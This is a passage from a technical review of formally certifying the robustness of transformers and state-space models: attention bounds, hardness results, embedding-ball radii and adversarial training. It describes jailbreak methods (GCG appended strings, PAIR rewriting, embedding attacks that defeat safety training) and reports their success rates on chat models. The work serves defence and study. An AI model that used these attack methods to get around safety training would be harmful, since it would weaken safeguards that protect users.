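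Both methods are exact here because only one ReLU's input changes sign within the box. In a real network, thousands do, and each adds some error. CROWN requires a backward pass for every quantity it bounds. A single zonotope bounds all the outputs, but its number of unknowns grows with depth, and the verifier has to merge some of them to keep the computation manageable.

### Why attention is harder

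A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, also contains attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head that reads at one position computes a query vector q from the token there. From each token j that it can attend to, it computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The score of token j is

*sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d,*

where d is the length of the key vectors. The softmax turns the scores into weights aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₗ), which are positive and sum to 1, and the head outputs Σ aⱼvⱼ.

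In the sentiment classifier above, the verifier only multiplied varying numbers by fixed weights. An attention head multiplies a query by a key, and both vary. They can even come from the same vector, because in many models a token attends to itself. For x in [−1, 1], x times x lies in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic that treats the two factors as independent gives [−1, 1].

Linear bounds do not fix this if the verifier treats the two factors of a product as unrelated. A linear lower bound on xy over the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] is at most −1 at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), because the product is −1 there. Halfway between two points, a linear function equals the average of its values at those points, so the bound is also at most −1 at (0, 0), where the true product is 0.

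*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) generalises this argument to every method that bounds a network one operation at a time. For the curved part of a function, meaning what remains after subtracting its best linear approximation, such a method adds up each operation's worst case instead of finding the single worst case that all the operations share. Layer normalisation, the step that rescales each token's vector, contains a variance, which is a sum of squares. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 components per token, bounding the squares one by one on a Euclidean ball overstates the curved part of the variance by a factor of 767, because it allows every component to change by the full radius at once. Changing the slopes of the linear bounds cannot remove this excess. Ataei ran α-CROWN, which tunes those slopes, for between 20 and 500 iterations on GPT-2 heads, and its typical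 bound barely changed.

Shi and colleagues carried linear bounds through transformers in 2020, and Bonaert and colleagues followed in 2021 with DeepT, which uses zonotopes. Both handled the product and the softmax as separate steps, which loosens the bounds. Later tests on pretrained models found a large gap between the share of cases that could be certified and the share that survived attack. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the token that receives the most attention from a head stays the same when every component of every input embedding can change by up to a small radius. In the second layer of BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters), CROWN certified 51.2% of cases at a radius of 0.002, while 95.0% survived attack. In the second layer of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), it certified 0.2% at a radius of 0.001, while 78.1% survived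 attack.

On GPT-2 small, CROWN even did worse than plain intervals, certifying 43.5% of first-layer cases compared with 52.3%. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the order of the arithmetic. An attention score in GPT-2 is the sum of 64 products of query and key components. Their interval method first multiplies the query and key weight matrices together, so contributions of +1 from one product and −1 from another cancel. CROWN bounds each product before adding them, so it counts both contributions at full size.

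### The softmax

After bounding the scores sⱼ, a verifier must bound the weighted average that the head computes. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with values −1, 0 and 4, and that exp(sⱼ) lies between 1 and 2 for each. Every weight then lies between 0.2 and 0.5. Choosing the worst weight for each value separately gives a lower bound of −1 × 0.5 + 0 + 4 × 0.2 = 0.3, but weights chosen this way need not add up to 1.

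In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) compute the exact minimum. They prove that it can be reached with every score at one end of its interval, using the high ends for the smallest values and the low ends for the rest. Once the K values are sorted, only K + 1 combinations need checking. In the example, the four candidates give 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 1, so the true minimum is 0.4.

The method was tested on small attention models that process images as sets of patches, not on language models. On a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones using 16 patches, it raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 20.3% to 77.8% at a pixel radius of 0.03. With all ten digits and a radius of 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%.

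Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can give a tighter bound using only the interval of each score. A tighter bound has to use information that the intervals discard, such as how a token's score varies with its value. Ataei gives the example of a token whose score rises as its value falls. Bounding the two separately combines the highest weight with the highest value, although no input produces both.

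Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi say attention is hard to verify because of the softmax, while Ataei says it is because of the product of query and key. The fast exact solution for the softmax supports Ataei's view, since the step from embeddings to scores then takes the most computation.

### How hard the exact answer is

Ataei proves that finding the exact worst case for one attention head is NP-hard when the query and a key both vary in boxes, even with only two tokens and fixed values. The proof starts from the maximum cut problem, which asks how to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Setting a component of the query or key token to one end of its interval or the other corresponds to assigning a point to a group. A verifier that always found the exact worst case quickly could therefore solve maximum cut quickly, which is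 possible only if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

Approximation has a similar limit. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can come within 1/200 of the output's total range on every head of this kind whose score can move over a range of between 1.12 and 2 units. Ataei adds that the largest score two tokens can produce is hard to estimate within any factor below a constant between 1.676 and 1.783. That result assumes the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard certain problems are to approximate.

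These results concern worst-case heads, and a trained head may be much easier to bound. They also concern boxes, and Ataei leaves the question open for Euclidean balls with more than two tokens or with values that vary.

With a fixed query, the problem becomes easy. Write hⱼ for the part of token j's value that matters to the property. The output can reach a level λ exactly when

*Σ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) ≥ 0*

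for some input. Each term now depends on one token only, so a program can maximise the terms separately, add them up and search for the highest λ that still works. This gives the exact worst case and the input that causes it. (The same approach solves listed substitutions exactly for one head, even when the query has a list of its own.) The query is fixed in the first layer if an attacker cannot change the token at the reading position, for example because the application always ends the prompt with its own text. In deeper layers the vector at that position has already absorbed information from the other tokens, so it varies too.

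### Keeping the products together

Ataei's certificate for a varying query introduces a new variable for every product of two varying quantities and restricts those variables jointly. In the example of x times x, the new variable Y stands for x², and the method requires the matrix with rows (1, x) and (x, Y) to be positive semidefinite, which here means Y ≥ x². Together with Y ≤ 1, this gives the correct range of [0, 1]. For a head, the matrix also contains the products of attention weights and token changes, so the bound accounts for both where the head attends and what it reads there. For the exponential in the softmax, the certificate uses the exponential itself as the lower bound and a straight line as the upper bound. A standard solver for conic programs, a class of optimisation problems that allows such constraints, can then compute the bound.

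The error of this bound shrinks with the square of the radius. The output moves roughly in proportion to the radius, so halving the radius halves the error as a fraction of that movement. An interval bound, by contrast, overstates the movement by about the same proportion however small the ball is. Ataei also gives an example in which the error shrinks no faster than the square of the radius, so this rate is the best possible for the method.

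The tests covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five prompts. Each token's vector, after normalisation, could move within a Euclidean ball whose radius was a fraction of the vector's length. The table shows how far the typical bound overshot, as a percentage of the output's true range. The overshoot is measured from the exact worst case when the query is fixed, and otherwise from the worst input that a search found.

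| Query | Radius as a share of vector length | Intervals | CROWN | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 570% | 2.0% | 0.39% |
| Fixed | 2% | 1,680% | 25.5% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 720% | 8.3% | 0.93% |
| Varying | 1% | 1,920% | 217% | 9.8% |

The conic bound was tighter than CROWN's in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. CROWN's error also shrank roughly in proportion to the square of the radius in these tests, though this scaling is unproven. The conic method's practical advantage is therefore a smaller error at every radius, with a proof of how the error changes with the radius.

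The bounds are useful only at small radii. Letting each vector change by up to 1% of its length typically makes the guaranteed upper limit of at least one attention weight about 14 times its lower limit. Ataei found that, on artificial heads, all the methods give loose bounds when the ranges are this wide. On GPT-2, with 5 to 13 tokens in view and a radius of 1%, only 37% of the conic certificates gave a bound that differed from the output for the worst input found by at most a tenth of the output's range.

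The conic certificate is also slow to compute. It takes about 22 seconds per head when the head can attend to five tokens and more than six minutes when it can attend to thirteen, while CROWN takes about a hundredth of a second. Ataei describes a version that needs less computation because its size grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, but did not measure how much accuracy it loses.

The solver returns only an approximate answer. In a preliminary run, its upper bound was too low in 230 of 60,154 cases, falling below a value that the problem can actually reach. Using such a bound directly could have produced a false certificate. The final method therefore recomputes a valid bound from the solver's approximate answer and adds an allowance for rounding. For GPT-2, this typically reduces the bound's accuracy by less than a millionth.

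Each of these certificates limits how far one attention head's output can move in one direction when the head's input stays within a ball around the original vectors. It does not guarantee that GPT-2's next token stays the same. That would require carrying the bounds through all twelve layers, and the curved parts of each layer would loosen them. For the curved part of a single GPT-2 layer, Ataei's theory predicts that CROWN's bounds will typically be about 140 times too loose. At the smaller radii tested, CROWN's actual bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times looser than predicted.

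### Whole models and a sampled remainder

Zhang and colleagues report results for complete models. They use constrained polynomial zonotopes, which allow terms such as α₁² and α₁α₂ as well as plain multiples of the unknowns α₁ and α₂. The square of an unknown lies between 0 and 1, so the method handles x times x correctly. The constraints are equations the unknowns must satisfy, for example that attention weights sum to 1.

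Carrying such a shape through several layers did not work. On an artificial four-layer model it certified nothing by the fourth layer, although 80% of the cases there survived attack at the same radius of 0.005. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace all the layers before the point of interest with one linear approximation at the original input x₀:

*f(x₀ + δ) = f(x₀) + Jδ + remainder.*

J is the matrix of derivatives at x₀, and the remainder is the approximation error. The linear part gives a zonotope directly, and the method adds a term to cover the remainder.

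For BERT-tiny, the property is that the sentiment label of an eight-token sentence does not change. For GPT-2 small, it is that the most likely next token stays the same. Computing derivatives for all 50,257 next tokens would take too much compute, so the method compares the 20 leading candidates by linear approximation. It rules out the rest by bounding how far the model's last internal vector can move.

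| Model | Property | Radius | Reported as certified | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | sentiment label | 0.002 | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-2 small | next token, full vocabulary | 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-2 small | next token, full vocabulary | 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-2 small | next token, full vocabulary | 0.002 | 40% | 90% |
| GPT-2 medium | most-attended token, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

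These radii are far below the distance between tokens, since even the closest pair in BERT-tiny's vocabulary is 0.030 apart. The largest model in the study is GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, but the result for it covers only attention in the second of 24 layers, on three inputs that took about 45 minutes each. Ladner, Mhadhbi and Althoff's earlier work with polynomial zonotopes handled transformers with at most ten layers and well under a million parameters.

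Zhang and colleagues also report that 90% of prompts pass for GPT-2 small at a radius of 0.002 when the next token only has to beat the other 19 leading candidates. They did not measure this separately. Of the 50 prompts, 20 passed the full test, 25 failed it but survived attack, and 5 failed both. The 90% assumes that the 25 prompts that survived only the attack passed the comparison among the top 20 and failed only on the rest of the vocabulary. This is plausible, since the bound for the rest of the vocabulary is conservative at this radius, but it makes the 90% equal to the share of prompts that survived attack.

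These whole-model figures count as certificates only if there is a proven upper limit on the remainder over the entire region. Zhang and colleagues estimate this limit by sampling 30 points, taking the largest error term they find and multiplying it by a safety factor, 1.5 for BERT-tiny. For the rest of GPT-2's vocabulary, they sample 20 points and multiply by 2. They call the results sound because a provable limit on the remainder also exists and is always larger than the sampled one, and because attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests (150 inputs at three radii each).

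The largest of 30 sampled values can be smaller than the true maximum, even if it is also smaller than a provable limit. Using the provable limit instead would make the method sound but almost useless, because on the four-layer test model the limit was at least 75 times the sampled estimate. After three layers, the limit reached 125 at a radius of 0.005, although normalisation keeps each number at that point within about 2.6 of zero before a learned rescaling.

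The attacks do not prove that the certificates are correct either. An earlier draft used a safety factor of 1.5 for GPT-2, and attacks changed the next token on two of the certified examples. Raising the factor to 2 removed both failures and lowered the certified share at the largest radius from 54% to 40%. A factor chosen to eliminate known failures may not prevent others. Even if the attacks could find every failure, finding none among 50 prompts would show only that the failure rate is below about 6%, at 95% confidence.

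Another problem with the remainder formula is that it multiplies all components of the error by one shared unknown. Suppose the approximation can be wrong by up to 0.1 in each of two class scores. If one error is +0.1 and the other −0.1, the margin between the scores changes by 0.2. With a shared unknown, both errors always have the same sign and size, so they cancel in the calculated margin. To enclose the error safely, each component needs its own unknown, which makes the bound looser.

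If the method is sound, the certified share can never exceed the share that survives attack on the same cases, but some of the published figures show that it does. In the fourth layer of the small test model, Zhang and colleagues report 85% certified and 80% surviving. For GPT-2 small, they also tested whether the first layer's heads keep a minimum amount of attention on a chosen token. At a radius of 0.001 they certified 95.4% of 480 cases, but only 89.0% survived attack, so attacks must have broken at least 31 certified cases. At a radius of 0.005 the figures are 85.4% and 44.8%. They present the higher certified share as a strength, explaining that the attack found inputs that break the property where the method certifies it. The first-layer results do not use the sampled remainder, so either the method has another fault or the two shares measure different things.

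The multi-layer and whole-model results are therefore estimates of what a tight verifier might prove, and have not been shown to be sound. Judging by the attacks, they are good estimates, but they are not statistical certificates either, because Zhang and colleagues state no probability that the sampled limit holds. The argument about which token receives the most attention in BERT-tiny's first layer is better supported, because the scores there are exact quadratic formulas in the input and the method bounds them term by term without sampling.

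### Contexts of any length

The methods so far need more computation as the prompt gets longer. Xie and Alanwar avoid this for state-space models such as Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that reads text one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. Each number h in the memory follows the rule

*new h = a × old h + u,*

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the model forgets, and u is what the new token contributes.

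Suppose a lies in [0.8, 0.9] and u in [−0.1, 0.1] for every token in the perturbed context. If h starts in [−1, 1], its next value is at most 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1 in size, so this one calculation shows that h stays in [−1, 1] for a context of any length. Intervals work well here because the recurrence multiplies each number only by a positive factor and does not rotate the memory, so it adds no wrapping effect. Xie and Alanwar prove that in some other recurrent networks the boxes can grow or stay wide even though the network's true memory contracts.

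The certificate covers a passage repeated any number of times before a document, with a different small change to each copy. A second version covers every context built from a given set of tokens, but in tests it was informative mainly when the set held a single token. To get useful bounds, the researchers trained small models with the certificate as part of the training goal. Models built on minGRU, a simplified recurrent layer, kept more than 80% accuracy in all three training runs, while Mamba fell below 78% in two of three. The guarantee applies to the network in exact arithmetic, not to a deployed version that rounds to single precision. It does not extend to transformers, whose attention has no fixed-size memory.

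### A loose bound or a fragile model

When a proof fails, the property may fail somewhere in the region, or the bound may be too loose. An attack can help tell which, because the true minimum margin lies between a sound lower bound and the lowest margin an attack has found.

If each component in the small sentiment classifier can vary by 0.3 instead of 0.2, the vector (2.3, 1.7) gives a margin of −0.2. The classifier therefore changes its answer within the box, and even a tighter verifier cannot certify it. With a variation of 0.2, the lowest margin an attack can find is 0.2, while interval bounds guarantee only that the margin is at least −0.2. Because zero lies between these values, the case is undecided until a tighter method, such as CROWN, raises the lower bound above zero.

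If no tighter method is available, a verifier can split the region and bound each part separately. Splitting does not change the model, so any improvement in the overall bound is a reduction in looseness. Ataei split on the attention scores for GPT-2 heads at a radius of 1%. With at most 24 solver runs per head, the typical gap between the bound and the worst input found fell from 8.7% of the output's range to 2.0%. The worst inputs found stayed the same, so most of the original gap was looseness in the bound.

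Solving an easier version of the problem exactly is another useful check. Ataei's exact solution for a fixed query showed that a repeated local search had already found the true worst case, to within a billionth of the spread of the values, in all 2,880 cases where the head could see five tokens. The remaining gap between the search result and the bound in those cases was therefore entirely due to the bound being loose. This makes the search's results more credible when the query varies, although it does not guarantee that the search finds the worst case there.

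The certified share alone does not distinguish these cases. In the CIFAR-10 example at 8/255 from the first section, the network was the main problem. GPT-2 small shows the opposite pattern at a radius of 0.002. Even if we accept the sampled bounds, 40% of prompts pass, attacks break 10%, and 50% are undecided.

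## What an embedding ball covers

A certified radius of 0.002 may be large or tiny, depending on how far apart the model's tokens are. In the five-token model, a ball of radius 0.4 around "good" contained no other token, while one of radius 0.6 also contained "bad". Comparing the radius with the distances between tokens in a real vocabulary shows which other texts, if any, a certificate covers.

### Comparing a radius with the spacing of tokens

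Let N(w, ε) be the number of tokens whose embeddings lie within ε of the embedding of token w, counting w itself. If every position in a prompt can move by up to ε independently, the ball around the prompt contains

*N(x₁, ε) × N(x₂, ε) × … × N(xₙ, ε)*

token sequences. The product is 1 as long as ε is smaller than the distance from each token in the prompt to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary. Finding those distances takes no verifier, only a comparison of each row of the embedding table with all the others. BERT-tiny's 30,522 tokens make about 466 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can go through in minutes.

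The radius and the spacing have to use the same measure of distance. "Bad" differs from "good" by 0.3 in one component and 0.4 in the other, so the Euclidean distance between them is 0.5 and the largest change to any component is 0.4. A ball of radius 0.45 around "good" therefore excludes "bad" if the radius is a Euclidean distance, but includes it if the radius limits the change to each component. The two measures can differ more when there are more components. BERT-tiny's embeddings have 128, so the corners of a cube that allows changes of 0.002 per component are 0.002 × √128 ≈ 0.023 from its centre in Euclidean distance. If the spacing is 0.030 per component, the cube would have to be 15 times as wide to reach the next token, but comparing 0.030 with 0.023 would wrongly suggest that it almost does.

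Researchers also divide the allowed change among the tokens in different ways. A limit on each component of the change lets every token move just as far in a long prompt as in a short one. A limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change is shared among the tokens, so if 100 tokens move equally far, each can move only a tenth as far as a single token moving alone.

The spacing also depends on where in the network it is measured. Many transformers normalise each token's vector before it reaches the first attention head. Apart from a learned rescaling, this step subtracts the mean of the vector's components from each component and divides the result by their standard deviation. The table shows the effect on three invented tokens.

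| Token | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.03, −0.01, −0.02) | (1.39, −0.46, −0.93) |
| B | (0.06, −0.02, −0.04) | (1.39, −0.46, −0.93) |
| C | (0.03, −0.02, −0.01) | (1.39, −0.93, −0.46) |

Before normalisation, B is 0.03 from A and C is 0.01 from A, measured by the largest difference in any component. After normalisation, B coincides with A, and C is 0.46 away. A ball of radius 0.02 around A therefore contains C but not B before normalisation, and B but not C afterwards. In models like BERT, the vector also includes a part that encodes the token's position. Before normalisation, this part cancels when we subtract the vectors of two tokens at the same position. After normalisation it no longer cancels, so the distance between the two tokens can depend on their position in the sentence.

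### The spacing in BERT-tiny

Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each token in BERT-tiny's vocabulary to its nearest neighbour. They defined distance as the largest difference in any one component, as they do for their certificates. The last column shows how those distances compare with 0.002, the largest radius at which they certify the model's sentiment label.

| Tokens with a neighbour at least this close | Distance | Multiple of 0.002 |
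|---|---|---|
| the closest pair | 0.030 | 15 |
| 10% | 0.072 | 36 |
| 25% | 0.093 | 47 |
| 50% | 0.106 | 53 |
| 75% | 0.119 | 60 |
| 90% | 0.134 | 67 |

Radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance between the closest pair and 1% to 2% of the median distance. Given those distances, the ball around any sentence contains no other text. Zhang and colleagues reported certificates for 95% of their test sentences at a radius of 0.002, but the only text each certificate covers is the sentence itself, and running the model once on that sentence already gives its label.

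According to the table, every vector in the ball lies within 0.002 of its own token and at least 0.028 from any other. Replacing each vector with the nearest token would therefore always recover the original sentence.

At a radius of 0.072, a tenth of the tokens in the vocabulary have at least one neighbour within that distance. A ball of this radius around eight tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary would have a 57% chance of containing a second text. The chance may be different for real sentences, because their words are not chosen at random and common words may be spaced differently from rare ones. For a certificate on one sentence, the relevant number is the smallest nearest-neighbour distance among its tokens.

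Zhang and colleagues apply the ball to what they call the post-embedding representation, but do not specify whether they measured the distances before or after normalisation. If they measured the distances before it and applied the ball after it, the comparison probably makes the ball look too large, because dividing by a small standard deviation spreads vectors out. Only tokens that point in almost the same direction, like A and B above, would move closer together. The ball would then very likely still contain one text, though the exact percentages would be wrong.

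Zhang and colleagues give no such table for GPT-2. Their GPT-2 radii of 0.0005 to 0.005 look similar to those for BERT-tiny, but the two models have separate embedding tables that may differ in scale, so the BERT-tiny percentages do not transfer to GPT-2. Ataei's GPT-2 radii would need a separate comparison, because they apply after normalisation and are fractions of each vector's length. Since GPT-2's weights are public, anyone who relies on these certificates can calculate both sets of distances.

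### A region built from five paraphrases

Zhang and colleagues also tried a region built from sentences. They took five paraphrases with equal numbers of tokens and averaged their vectors at each position t to get a centre cₜ. Writing pₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ for the vector of paraphrase i at that position, the region consists of all

*zₜ = cₜ + α₁(pₜ⁽¹⁾ − cₜ) + … + α₅(pₜ⁽⁵⁾ − cₜ),*

where each α lies between −1 and 1. Setting α₂ to 1 and the others to 0 gives the second paraphrase, so the region is certain to contain all five sentences.

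The region also contains much more than the convex hull of the paraphrases. Suppose one component is 4 in the first paraphrase and −1 in the other four. The hull allows values from −1 to 4, but the formula allows values from −8 to 8. But because the same five weights apply at every position, the region usually leaves out sentences that mix words from different paraphrases, which separate boxes at each position would include.

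The resulting region is up to 3,500 times as wide as the ball. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare two attention heads in BERT-tiny's first layer on three sets of paraphrases. Both heads passed all the tests with the ball of radius 0.002, but their results differed with the paraphrase region.

| Test over the paraphrase region | Head 0 | Head 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positions where the most-attended token provably stays the same | 43–57% | 0–57% |
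| Share where chosen tokens provably keep at least 20% of the attention | 71% | 14–71% |
| Width of the certified range for entropy, a measure of how evenly the head spreads its attention | about 0.68 | 0.88–1.41 |

The ranges for the first two tests overlap, and only the entropy test separates the heads on every set of paraphrases. The percentages are all multiples of one seventh, so each was probably calculated from seven positions. A lower certified share could also mean that the bound is looser for head 1, not that its attention is less stable. The experiment is small, but it shows that testing a region containing several real sentences can reveal a difference that does not show up in a region containing only one.

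The width of the region is also a clue to where the ball sits. Even the smaller radius, 0.001, gives 3.5 when multiplied by 3,500, which is 33 times the median distance between nearest neighbours. The generous formula accounts for part of that ratio, but words in one embedding table would not normally lie so far apart compared with their nearest neighbours. The most likely explanation is that Zhang and colleagues applied both regions after normalisation and measured the token distances before it.

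### Changed vectors, unchanged tokens

Another way to check whether a perturbation corresponds to a different text is to convert the changed vectors back into tokens. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* with Llama 3.2 3B, a much larger model than BERT-tiny, on six tasks that included detecting anger in tweets and writing headlines. For each input, they moved the embeddings one step in the direction that most increased the model's error, keeping the total change across the whole input within a Euclidean distance of 0.1. They then matched each changed vector to the token whose embedding pointed most nearly in the same direction, as measured by cosine similarity.

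No token changed in any of the six tasks. The original token's cosine similarity was at least 0.073 higher than that of the next closest token, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The lookup covers only the vectors the attack produced, so it does not prove that every vector within the budget would return the original token.

Small changes to the vectors can still lower a model's scores substantially. In a separate test, an attack on the input embeddings lowered the model's average score across the six tasks from 53.15 to 32.34. Liu and colleagues do not specify the size of that attack, so some of its vectors might correspond to different tokens. Including small perturbations in training raised the score under attack to 39.63 and the ordinary score to 55.43.

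A chatbot user who can only type text cannot cause this drop in score, but the drop shows how sharply the model's output changes around an ordinary input.

### What a small ball is good for

Continuous regions suit an attacker who can write vectors into the model, because a region of token sequences would not include those inputs. Zhang and colleagues chose the ball with such attackers in mind and explicitly leave word substitutions out of scope.

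The radius applies to this attacker only if something keeps the attacker's vectors within it. A service that accepts embeddings could reject any vector more than ε from the nearest token. However, if ε is less than half the distance between tokens, the service could remove the perturbation by replacing each vector with the nearest token's. Given Zhang's distances, this would work in BERT-tiny for any change below 0.015, more than seven times the largest certified radius for the sentiment label. A certificate is more useful where the service has to accept vectors that correspond to no token, such as those a model computes from an image. Someone who runs the model on their own machine faces no limit. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, found that unrestricted embedding attacks defeat safety training in open-weight models, whose parameters are public.

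Some small changes to embeddings involve no attacker. Suppose a developer saves memory by storing the embedding table with 8 bits per number, and the entries lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The 256 available values are 1/255 apart, so rounding moves each entry by at most about 0.00196. If the ball applies directly to the embeddings, a certificate at a radius of 0.002 covers this change for the certified sentence, but not rounding in the rest of the network. If the ball applies after normalisation, the developer first has to work out how much normalisation enlarges the error.

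A ball can also be used to measure how stable a component's behavior is. Wang and colleagues had identified two heads in GPT-2 small's first layer that attend to an earlier copy of the same word. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 prompts with a repeated name, and asked whether the most-attended token could change within the ball. At a radius of 0.0005, they certified the first head on all 60 prompts and the second on one. An ordinary test already showed a difference, since on the unaltered prompts the first head attended to the earlier copy in all 60 cases and the second in only 36. The missing certificates mean that a very small change might redirect the second head even where it behaves as expected.

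Such measurements can help decide which attention heads to remove from a model. Zhang and colleagues trained 20 tiny transformers, each with two heads and only 1,218 parameters, and removed one head from each. When they chose the head by its certified stability, the models kept an average accuracy of 84.5% under attack, compared with 78.5% when they chose by the size of the gradient, a standard measure of how much a small change in the input affects the error. They leave open whether the advantage would appear in a real language model.

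### Training on balls and testing on text

The most practical argument for continuous regions is that training on them can make a model more resistant to text attacks. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) showed this for chat models with two to seven billion parameters in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Earlier training used attacks made of real tokens, which require a slow search. Attacks on embeddings are much faster to find because the program can follow the gradient directly. The researchers report that their training took at least 299 times less computation than the earlier method.

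Each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal. The program first takes ten gradient steps to find a perturbation that makes the harmful reply more likely, keeping each token's vector within a Euclidean ball whose radius is proportional to the average length of the model's embeddings. It then adjusts the model so that, on the perturbed request, the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful reply less likely. To keep the model helpful, one version of the training also includes ordinary conversations, and another compares the model with the original model.

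Xhonneux and colleagues then attacked the trained models with text, using 40 harmful requests. On Zephyr-7B, the success rate of GCG, which searches for a string of tokens to append to the request, fell from 75% to 5%. The success rate of PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, fell from 87.5% to 10%. On Mistral-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's fell only from 90% to 77.5%.

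The perturbations themselves caused the improvement against GCG. The same fine-tuning without them changed GCG's success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, while fine-tuning with perturbations made in just one gradient step lowered it by 62.5 points on Gemma 2B. Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's resistance to embedding attacks and its resistance to GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 fits a comparison of only four models, so the correlation is weaker evidence than 0.99 suggests. The training also lowered Zephyr's score for conversation quality from 7.28 to 5.51 out of 10, and under one version of it Phi-3-mini answered only 65% of a set of harmless requests, down from 97.5%.

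*MIXAT* (2025) changes the centre of the ball. Its training first rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then searches for a perturbation around the rewritten version:

*region = every p + δ, where p is a paraphrase of the request and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.*

By default, half of the training batches use these balls and half use balls around the original requests. The next table compares this method with a rerun of Xhonneux's training. "Any attack" is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one method succeeded. The methods included GCG, PAIR, other rewriting attacks and the plain request. The last column shows how many of 250 harmless requests the model answered.

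| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | none | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| | balls round originals | 12.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| | balls round paraphrases too | 12.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama3-8B | none | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| | balls round originals | 7.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| | balls round paraphrases too | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
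| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 70.0% | 82.5% | 100% | 99.2% |
| | balls round originals | 5.0% | 72.5% | 92.5% | 52.4% |
| | balls round paraphrases too | 5.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| | balls round originals | 12.5% | 65.0% | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| | balls round paraphrases too | 7.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 47.2% |

Training on balls around the original requests protected well against appended strings but much less against rewriting. On Llama3-8B, the rewriting attack PAIR succeeded slightly more often after this training than before. Adding balls around paraphrases closed most of the gap between the two kinds of protection, but the model still refused more than half of the harmless requests in three of the four cases.

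Two further comparisons in *MIXAT* show that the centre of the ball matters. After training on paraphrases without any perturbation, Zephyr-7B was vulnerable to at least one attack on 77.5% of requests. Adding balls around the originals, but not around the paraphrases, reduced this to 22.5%, compared with 15.0% for the full method. The last difference is three of the 40 requests, but Llama3-8B showed a similar pattern, with 37.5% and 25.0%.

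These results are evidence of transfer, not certificates. Training and testing both rely on searches that can miss harmful inputs. Even an attack that fails on all 40 requests could have a true success rate of up to 7%, at 95% confidence. Proving every ball safe would not explain the results either, because the text attacks lie outside the balls. GCG adds tokens to the end of a request, while every point in a ball has the same number of vectors as the request at its centre.

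The training balls probably contain few texts besides their centres, if any. If a token's embedding has average length and the radius is a tenth of that length, another token can lie in the ball only if the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.995. At 0.3 times that length, the largest radius that Xhonneux and colleagues list, the similarity must be at least 0.954. In Liu's test on Llama 3.2 3B, no rival token's similarity exceeded about 0.93. Liu tested a different model, so the comparison is only a rough guide. It suggests that training on a region containing a single text can improve a model's behaviour on many texts outside the region, even though a certificate over that region would guarantee nothing about them.

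### When a ball contains the text attacks

Proving a property for every vector in an embedding ball proves it for an attacker's text only if that text is in the ball. An attacker has only finitely many tokens, but the ball's infinitely many vectors don't by themselves make it a cautious choice, because they may not include the texts the attacker could send. For example, the ball of radius 0.002 in BERT-tiny contains infinitely many vectors but only one text.

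The ball contains every text in an attacker's set only if each text has the same number of tokens as the original and the radius at each position is at least the distance to the furthest substitute. It can't cover an attack that adds or removes tokens, however large the radius. A ball around the median BERT-tiny token must have a radius of 0.106 to reach even the nearest neighbour, which may not be a word an attacker would choose. A synonym from a list may be further away, and a ball that reaches it also contains every closer token, including any that reverse the meaning.

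If the radius reaches all the substitutes, the ball is a conservative superset of those texts, and a sound certificate over it covers them. But the property may be too hard to prove over a ball that large, or it may be false there. In tests on GPT-2 small's first layer, Zhang and colleagues certified that the most-attended token stays the same in 70.2% of cases at a radius of 0.001, but in only 9.6% at 0.005. The share that survived attack also fell, from 72.7% to 24.6%, so most of the failures at the larger radius are real changes in the model's attention and not the result of loose bounds. These drops followed a fivefold increase in the radius, whereas in BERT-tiny, going from 0.002 to the median neighbour takes a 53-fold increase. Anyone who publishes an embedding certificate for use against text attacks should therefore report how many token sequences the ball contains, along with its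 radius.

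## Certifying lists of substituted words and characters

The direct way to ensure that a region contains the texts an attacker could send is to list the allowed replacements for each word and build the region from their embeddings. The verifier looks up the embedding of every listed word, encloses the embeddings at each position in a simple shape, and propagates the shapes through the network with the interval rules described earlier. If the property holds for everything in the shapes, it holds for every text formed from the lists.

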